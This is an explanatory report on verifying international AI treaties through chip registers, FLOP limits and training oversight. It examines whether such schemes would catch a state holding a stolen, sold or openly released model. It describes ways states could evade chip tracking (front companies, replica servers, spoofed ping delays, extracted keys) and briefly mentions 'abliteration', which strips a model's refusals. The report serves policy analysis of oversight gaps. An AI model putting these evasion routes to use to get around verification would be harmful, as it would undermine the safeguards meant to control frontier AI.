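# Verifying AI treaties by counting chips and logging training, and whether this would reveal a stolen or transferred model

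## What the proposed agreements measure, and how a state can hold a model it did not train

International AI verification means checking whether states keep their promises about advanced AI. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements in which states would promise not to train AI models beyond a certain size, and most of the drafts rely on hardware to check compliance. States would register their AI chips (processors specialised for training and running AI models), move them into data centers open to inspection, and let outsiders check what the chips compute. These drafts are mainly designed to catch a state that trains a forbidden model in secret. But a state can also steal such a model or receive it from someone else, and a system that monitors chips and training logs may well miss that.

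### Weights, training and FLOP

A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. The paper includes a full draft treaty and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans.

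Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the model's answers. Post-training adjusts the weights further after this long first stage, for example to make the model follow instructions or write better code. Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips compute outputs from them. Anyone with the weights file, suitable software and enough chips can do inference without the training data or any knowledge of how the developer made the model.

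To say how much training is too much, the drafts use the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word), is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

while inference costs about 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training it costs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Getting it to write one token costs 2 × 10¹¹, so for the price of training it once, its owner could have it write 30 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight the whole file comes to 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

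The usual unit of computing speed is the H100-equivalent. One H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s would take a week to train the invented model at full theoretical speed, and much longer in practice. Three have enough memory to hold the trained model.

### Why the drafts count chips

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. Computation needs chips, which are convenient to police. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, gives several reasons. Training at the frontier requires huge amounts of hardware, usually in large and fairly conspicuous data centers. A single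 company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A state can also count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Outsiders have already begun counting chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite public research that traces more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner.

Model weights are data, which makes them harder to track than chips. A chip is in one building at a time, and when it changes hands the old owner no longer has it. A file of weights can be copied perfectly while the original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A complete chip count sets an upper limit on how much training a state can have done on those chips, but it does not show which models the state has stored.

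The side that checks compliance is the verifier, and the side whose chips it checks is the inspected party (technical papers often say "prover"). In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both. Researchers assume that a party that cheats wants to hide it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, build this assumption into their definition of a verification method. They consider fairly elaborate evasions, such as putting data centers underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, and buying through shell companies. The assumption is sensible because a method that works only when declarations are honest would miss any violation a party tried to hide.

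But the rest of their setup is poorly suited to detecting an acquired model. Wasil and colleagues look for two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centers. A state that runs a stolen model on properly declared chips has committed neither. They also want warnings to come before the cheating state gains any meaningful advantage. A big training run gives the verifier weeks or months to notice something, but a state that obtains a copy of a trained model gains the advantage the same day.

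### The proposals and their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Aguirre's proposal would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, require the custodians of AI hardware to report their computation to it, and make the agreed limits legally binding.

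| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Licenses or monitors computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents) |
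| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) |

The other four describe methods without specifying the limit. They are a paper by Wasil and colleagues, a long study by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, a six-layer verification scheme by Baker and colleagues, and a catalogue of up to a hundred policies by Scher and Thiergart.

The loosest ban allows a thousand times as much training computation as the strictest, a large gap for proposals that share most of their mechanisms. Training the invented model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under the MIRI draft and legal under Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. Under the remaining two proposals, it would fall below the threshold for a training license. The MIRI draft deliberately sets its limit below the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that the largest models of 2024 had already used, according to Wasil and colleagues.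 Scher and colleagues want a margin for better algorithms, which by the estimate they cite cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. The loosest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 100,000 H100-equivalents nearly four months to reach at full theoretical speed.

The two training columns are irrelevant to a state that only runs a model. The speed column could matter, though not much, because at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the speed at which Miotti and colleagues would start to require a licence, the invented model could in theory write half a million tokens a second. Adapting the model would be restricted, because post-training is a form of training. The MIRI draft caps it, and Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. Scher and colleagues write that their framework concentrates on preventing training, and that controls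 on inference would have to be more invasive.

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI training or counts chips, and the existing diplomatic texts are much softer. The Paris Call of 9 November commits its signatories to work on common evaluation methods, independent testing and incident reporting, but sets no limit on computation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders and nine companies as signatories (early press reports counted six countries and ten companies); neither the United States nor China is among them. The French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework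 to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, which Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported as a useful step from a summit without major breakthroughs. The closest thing to groundwork for a treaty is a research paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses checks based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

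### Four routes to an acquired model

An acquired model is a frontier model held by a party that did not train it. The obvious way to acquire one is theft, in which intruders copy the weights over a network or an employee takes a copy. The developer still has its own copy, so it may never notice the theft, and if it does, it may prefer not to disclose it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls securing frontier models against sophisticated physical and digital attacks a key challenge.

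A partner, such as an allied government or a company acting with its government's approval, can also hand over the weights in secret. For a verifier this is probably worse than theft, since both sides hide the transfer and there is no victim to report it. Nuclear diplomats have long treated transfer as a separate violation. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues quote as a precedent, forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer such weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly. Unlike model weights, however, a warhead has to be physically transported.

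A sale resembles a secret transfer, except that the buyer pays, and payments leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. A payment for weights would be harder to recognise, because the buyer can describe it as almost any software or consulting contract. If no rule forbids a developer from licensing its weights to a foreign government, the sale may also be lawful, and neither side needs to hide it.

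Another route is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It is the only one of the four routes that developers use routinely and in public. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both above the MIRI limit. They counted between 50 and 100 models above that limit in mid-2025. They accept that a treaty could not stop people from using the openly released ones, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Smaller modifications can matter too. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge a risk from "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

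Two related cases don't count as acquisition. A state may train a new model on the outputs of someone else's model, which is called distillation, but it then has a training run of its own to hide. A state that uses a model over the internet never holds the weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

### Recorded, flagged, attributed

A verification system could be said to "detect" an acquired model whether it produced a log entry that nobody read or proved a theft, so three narrower terms are useful.

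An acquired model is *recorded* if the system holds some trace of it. The trace might be a fingerprint of the weights in a chip's memory, logged at a declared site (a data center the state has reported to the verifier). The model is *flagged* if the trace conflicts with something the inspected party has declared. It is *attributed* if the verifier can show that it came from someone else.

Suppose a state declares 100 H100-equivalents that it has owned for one year. Running constantly at full speed, they could have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The log at the site contains a fingerprint of the invented model, which took twice that many to train. If the state has declared the model as home-grown, an inspector who compares the declaration with the chip count will flag it, because those chips could not have produced it. But if the agreement doesn't require states to declare which models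 they hold or where the models came from, even a flawless record of a stolen model may not contradict anything the state has declared. A verifier can attribute an openly released model in minutes by comparing it with the public file, but if the state declared it honestly, there is nothing to flag.

A flagged model is hard to attribute because the mismatch in the example has two explanations. The state either got the model from outside or trained it on chips it is hiding. A verifier working under a treaty about training will naturally suspect hidden chips. If the model came from outside, the verifier may spend months searching for a data center that doesn't exist. To settle the question, it needs something to compare the weights with, most likely a fingerprint from the original developer, who has commercial and security reasons not to give one to an international body. Even a perfect match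 would prove only where the weights came from, not whether they were stolen or the developer took part in the transfer.

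## Deciding whether the rule covers making, holding or running a model

An inspector who finds a stolen model can report a breach only if the treaty forbids making the model, holding a copy or running it. Most of the drafts focus on making. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows the consequences of this focus most clearly, because it is written like a finished treaty, with definitions and numbered duties.

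### What the MIRI draft forbids

In Article I, the main promise, each party agrees not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), or try to, and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it "as described in this Agreement". Article II defines ASI as an AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Deploying a model includes running it, so Article I applies to an acquired model that meets this definition. For any weaker model, Article I covers only the activities that later articles describe, because of the words "as described in this Agreement".

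Those activities are mostly training. Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, which for a current model means its weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count. Copying a model file or answering a prompt doesn't count, because neither optimises the weights.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A party planning a smaller run that still exceeds 10²² FLOP must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's inspectorate, and show the CTB all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission.

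Suppose a party acquires a frontier model that someone else trained before the agreement took effect. The draft treats the party's possible next steps as follows.

| What the party does | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Steals, buys or accepts the weights | No rule against it |
| Stores them | No rule against it |
| Runs the model unchanged | Allowed, unless the model is ASI (Article I) |
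| Gets better results with better prompts | Allowed, since the weights do not change |
| Post-trains it with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight (Article IV) |
| Post-trains it with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs a report and approval in advance (Article IV) |
| Post-trains it with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned (Article IV) |
| Uses it for banned AI research | Banned, because the research is (Article VIII) |
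| Gives a copy to another state | No rule against it |

The unsupervised allowance is fairly generous. At roughly six operations per weight per token, 10²² FLOP would train the invented 100-billion-weight model on another 17 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft lets a party keep outside declared sites, could do this in about a week. Articles II and IV don't specify whether successive runs on the same weights count together toward the limit, so a party could perhaps do a run just below it every week and argue that each was separate.

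The definition of post-training also covers any training on a model created before the agreement. Otherwise, the owner of an old model could resume the original training and claim the higher limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the higher limit would allow a single run to add 25% to the original training, while the lower limit for post-training allows 2.5%. The cap can also be applied without knowing the model's history, because it is the same for a stolen model as for one the party trained itself.

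Scher and colleagues cap only modification because they accept that a treaty could not stop people from using the many old models already released openly. That reason is sensible for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but weaker for a closed model, which may exist only on its developer's servers and one thief's. The draft does not distinguish between open and closed models.

Article IV requires a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds to report it to the CTB. Suppose a party stole a model that had been trained in violation of the treaty after the treaty took effect. If that party realised how much computation the training had used, it would have to report the training run, but not its own copy of the model.

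### No duty to guard weights or refuse them

None of Articles I to XV requires a party to protect its model weights, or forbids it from giving them to another state or possessing a model it did not train. Article VI restricts only transfers of chips and the equipment for making them. Article VIII forbids parties from assisting banned research by providing "controlled tools". A lawyer might try to stretch that phrase to cover a model able to do AI research, but the draft never defines it.

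The clauses that come closest have other purposes. Article XIII lets the CTB test models that parties have trained under the agreement, and adds that parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. This restriction appears in a paragraph about the CTB's own tests, and is evidently meant to stop one state from using the inspectorate to get at another's models. Even if it were read alone, as a ban on theft, it would permit a gift or a sale, because the owner consents to both.

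The draft's security clauses are similarly one-sided. They place a general duty of security on the inspectorate but not on the developers, who hold the most valuable weights. The CTB must maintain robust security, which it needs because Article IV entitles it to ask for copies of models during and after a monitored run. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of a training facility.

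Only Article XV mentions deploying systems above the thresholds. A state that withdraws must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy such systems afterwards. This is done by removing or disabling its large chip clusters, but the state keeps its files.

These omissions also affect inspections and whistleblower protections. Article X lets parties request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, when they have credible information about "dangerous AI activities", a term that Article II ties to Articles IV to IX. Possessing a stolen model isn't one of those activities. The CTB may elaborate the term, but adding a whole new prohibition would probably take an amendment, which the United States and China must both agree to. The whistleblower protections are slightly broader. They cover people who report hidden chips, undeclared data centers, forbidden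 training, false declarations, or anything else that poses a serious risk of human extinction. An employee who reported a stolen model would have to rely on the last category.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains precedents for a broader rule. It forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, and controls the acquisition, retention and use of certain chemicals as well as their production. Scher and colleagues quote these provisions in their commentary to support their restrictions on selling chips. Their report lists protecting AI projects against proliferation outside the treaty text, in an appendix of measures that governments could begin today.

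### Why limit only training

Leaving inference alone was deliberate. A treaty that reliably prevented the training of dangerous models would not need a clause about theft, because there would be no dangerous models to steal.

A rule on training models would also be much easier to verify than a rule on running them. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, gives the most recent version of this argument in *The Closing Window* (2026). He notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Inspectors could monitor everyone able to train such a model by watching a limited number of large sites, but to monitor everyone able to run it, they would also have to find and watch small clusters.

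Getting rid of a dangerous model once it exists is even harder, because developers spread copies of the weights over many chips during training and save intermediate versions. Barnett considers verifying the deletion of weights an unsolved problem, since even a state that had erased every copy might be unable to convince its rivals. He rates failures of chip monitoring as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

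There is also an ethical argument for covering only the making of models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system in which chips log traces of the training they do. He acknowledges that a forbidden model, once trained, can spread undetectably and run on consumer hardware. Chip-level enforcement against this would mean policing what people do on their own computers, which he considers highly unacceptable. He therefore declares the spread of trained models "beyond the scope of this work" and focuses on whether and how anyone creates them.

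Countries are also more likely to accept a treaty that allows inference. Scher and colleagues want countries to keep the services they already have, and treat continued, supervised use of AI chips as a reward for joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement might end. He takes a cap on training computation as his standard design and also expects that states would remain free to deploy systems at least as powerful as today's.

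Scher and colleagues say that a treaty must control inference as well as training if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. Under the regime he describes, states may keep running existing models because those models are not dangerous in this sense.

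The case for a training-only rule therefore depends on a factual claim about the models that exist when the treaty takes effect, and that claim can go out of date.

### The judgment of August 2025 and the evidence since

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They concluded that this would make monitoring easier, since checking whether someone is making a new model is much simpler than checking that an old one isn't doing dangerous work.

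By October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had directly measured part of this ability. *TasteVal* tests how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, a skill they call experimental research taste. They wrote eight new tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed each experiment and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run to keep programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

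For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Their main measure was the computing time the human needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

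The trend may matter more than the score. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. In late 2025, three doublings before Opus 5.5, the best models would have been a little under a third as efficient as the experts. On this measure, MIRI's judgment was reasonable when they made it but out of date about a year later.

 

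These results don't show that a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 could run a frontier laboratory. The benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks with quick, easily checked results. The models' final scores, as opposed to their efficiency, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. An efficiency of 2.3 in choosing small experiments also falls far short of making the whole research process 2.3 times as fast. But the MIRI draft depends on some confidence that models can't drive AI research, not just a lack of proof that they can, and these results make that confidence hard to justify.

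The experiments were also very small. Forty hours on one H100, even at full theoretical speed, comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventieth of the level at which the draft begins to monitor training. Real advances can come from work on nearly this scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett which found that developers had produced around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

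The draft's main protection against such work is the scarcity of people who can do it. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work, as Article IX proposes. An acquired model that can do research undermines this protection. Scher writes that a secret project needs both experts and computing power until AI systems become good enough at research, after which it needs only computing power. He expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

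### What a training limit still prevents

A defender of the training-only rule can accept all this and reply that the acquired model will stay at its present level. The rule lets its new owner run it, but not post-train it heavily or use it to produce a much larger successor. If the model generates a better training method, the method still has to be tested, and serious tests need a lot of chips.

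There is decent evidence for the last step. Scher reports that people in the industry say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several major innovations changes with the scale of training. A secret project with a few dozen chips could therefore collect promising ideas without learning which ones matter at the frontier. Its researchers would want to test them on the large clusters, which are monitored.

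Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research, whether a person or a stolen model had invented it. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques already provides the basis for this check. This check is probably the best defence a training-only treaty has against an acquired model, and it doesn't require the verifier to know that the model exists.

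How long it would hold is uncertain. The review covers only monitored chips, and as Scher concedes, it cannot stop a party from developing new methods in a secret data center and using them there. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates that this requirement has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the requirement would fall below the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate.

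A ban on research should slow this down. Scher guesses, and calls the figure speculative, that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. But the threat of prison doesn't deter copies of a model, and a government that has stolen one and is running it in secret has already accepted the risk of exposure. The CTB's director can change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. To use that power well, the director would have to know about progress that the secret project has strong reason to hide.

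The reply also addresses only further advances. An acquired model may be able to help with cyberattacks or weapons as soon as it arrives, and a limit on training would not prevent this. That gap may be acceptable to Scher and colleagues, whose first concern is superintelligence, but it would be serious for a government that wants a treaty mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from its rivals.

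### Adding rules on holding and running

A rule on running models is the obvious addition. Barnett describes two forms, in which inspectors either look for prohibited uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Scher leans toward a list of approved models, because nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of forbidden research. Either form works only on chips that inspectors can monitor, and a party with a stolen model would prefer to run it on chips they can't monitor.

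A ban on holding a model is easy to write but very hard to verify, because no inspector can establish that a country contains no copy of a file that fits on a portable drive. The ban could still be useful, because an intelligence report that a party had stolen a rival's model would then be evidence of a violation and could justify an inspection. Under the present draft, the CTB has no grounds to act on such a report.

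The treaty could also put duties on the developer. Shavit suggests that a regulator might approve a large training run only if the developer improves its security against theft. This condition would suit the looser proposals, which license frontier training up to 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have little effect in the MIRI draft, because the runs that still need approval are small and the models most worth stealing are older than the treaty. The draft would need a separate duty to guard the weights of those older models. Even then, Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

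Finke sketches a different kind of rule, based on what a system can do. A treaty might restrict any AI that can replicate itself without help, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, however its owner obtained it. But Finke acknowledges that no one has yet defined these capability levels in a way that would withstand a determined effort to get around the definition.

A more modest change would require parties to declare which large models they run at declared sites and where each one came from. A state using an openly released model would name it. A state using a stolen one would have to leave it out or lie about its origin, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the evidence from the state's chips. Article X already protects whistleblowers who report false declarations.

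## Building and checking the chip register

Inspectors can check any activity a treaty covers only on chips they know about. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore include a chip register, a list of AI chips and their locations that the parties keep current and open to inspection. Scher and colleagues set out a procedure for one in Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes another as part of a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield thinks this agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China, whereas the MIRI draft depends on both the US and China.

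### From declaration to destruction

Under the MIRI draft, each party must submit a register of its covered chip clusters (sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents) within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, their interconnects (the links that let chips work together on one task), and, "where available", serial numbers or other unique identifiers. Article V doesn't require it to name the chips' owners or users. Belfield's register would track ownership, and could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC, which makes them; and four large buyers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta).

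Without identifiers, a party could show inspectors the same thousand chips at two sites in turn. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique digital ID, or having the manufacturer add one physically during production.

The next step is a chain of custody, a record of who was responsible for each chip and when. In Belfield's design, if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives every company a reason to check its customers. The MIRI draft lets the inspectorate, the CTB, demand these records. It also requires a party to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, at home or abroad. The CTB must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, a party may move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. The literal wording of the notice rule covers even a single loose chip that the register doesn't list.

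For international transfers, the sender and the receiver must both coordinate with the CTB. Trade statistics show why both are needed. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap, which neither country's figures would have revealed alone, consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips.

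Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the CTB certifies their destruction. Otherwise a party could write off working chips as scrap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacement each year. At that rate, 90,000 chips in a stock of 20 million would fail each year. The draft also bans salvaging parts without the CTB's permission.

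Each party must update its register at least every 90 days. If a party ignored the notice rule, a thousand H100s could disappear just after one update and return just before the next, in theory performing 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in between, nearly eight times the draft's limit on training.

With all these records, the inspectorate can do a simple calculation:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips in transit − chips destroyed − exempt chips

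Suppose that manufacturers report making a million chips. The parties have registered 940,000, another 20,000 are in transit, and the CTB has certified the destruction of 25,000. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for. Some of these may be held legally in clusters too small to register, but the inspectorate can only estimate how many. Scher and colleagues considered requiring parties to register all such chips but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once the parties have catalogued the clusters.

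### Tracking new chips from the factory

Article VI makes the first term in this calculation reliable for new chips. The CTB would monitor production of the main processor and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside it, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. It would follow each finished chip through sale and transport to its installation in a declared cluster. Any factory that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between parties would normally be approved, and sales to outsiders would normally be refused.

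A chip register is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC makes most of the processors, and Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

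This concentration also lets inspectors cross-check production. Each chip model uses a fixed number of processors and memory stacks, so inspectors could compare the output of TSMC, the memory makers and the packaging lines. To hide a large batch, a party would need false records from several companies, mostly in different countries. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips currently infeasible. They add that if tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether by closing only a handful of plants.

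But a factory can count its chips correctly and still be wrong about who receives them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, a register based on TSMC's customer list would have had the right total but listed the front companies instead of Huawei. This is a good reason to track chips past the sale to where they are installed, as Article VI requires.

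China's own chip production is harder to track. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Records from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can't confirm how many chips a Chinese factory has made from Chinese parts, so inspectors would need access to the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less confident and argues that the period in which concentration makes such controls possible is already shrinking.

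### Checking that the chips are where they should be

A register that is complete when declared can be wrong a week later if chips have moved. Most work on checking registers concerns US export controls, where American officials want to know whether chips sold to Malaysia, for example, are still there. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes ways restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia.

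The oldest method is to visit the site and compare serial numbers with the list. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective but expensive, and describe an alleged attempt to defeat it. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware.

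They also suggest random return requests. The verifier picks serial numbers from the register, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. This is more likely to expose a diversion when more chips are missing. If a party has diverted 1% of its registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it has diverted only three chips out of a million, enough to run the invented 100-billion-weight model, the verifier would have to recall about 63% of its chips for the same chance.

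#### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based location verification avoids moving either inspectors or chips. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

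distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × delay in milliseconds

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the landmark, and using several landmarks narrows down the area. Indirect cable routes and processing time add to the delay, so the result is approximate. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond corresponds to about 20 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to roughly that distance at best.

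*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, including satellite positioning, network analysis and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET found all the other methods insufficiently secure. Its rejection of mail-in inspections conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate return requests highly, although they themselves warn that an owner could send a replica or move a serial number onto another chip.

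In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the CSET team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The study recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers.

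CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates were lower. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which proposed such a scheme in 2024, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same research, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest of these figures is small for a treaty between major powers, so cost is unlikely to determine whether they adopt the scheme.

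The technical limits are more serious, and CSET believes they have received too little attention. Pings reach only chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so they can't locate a chip stored unplugged in a warehouse or shipping container. An operator can delay the replies to make a location vaguer, or use fast private cables to make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. Someone who takes control of a landmark can falsify the measurements. Tee and Happel add in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. In small tests, this method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy.

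An arms-control treaty also needs more precise chip locations than export controls do. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, so an error of 20 miles rarely matters. Treaty inspectors need to know whether it is in the declared building or a warehouse across town. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles, which could hold both a declared data center and a hidden one. Pings could help detect chips that leave a country, but inspectors would still have to count the chips inside it.

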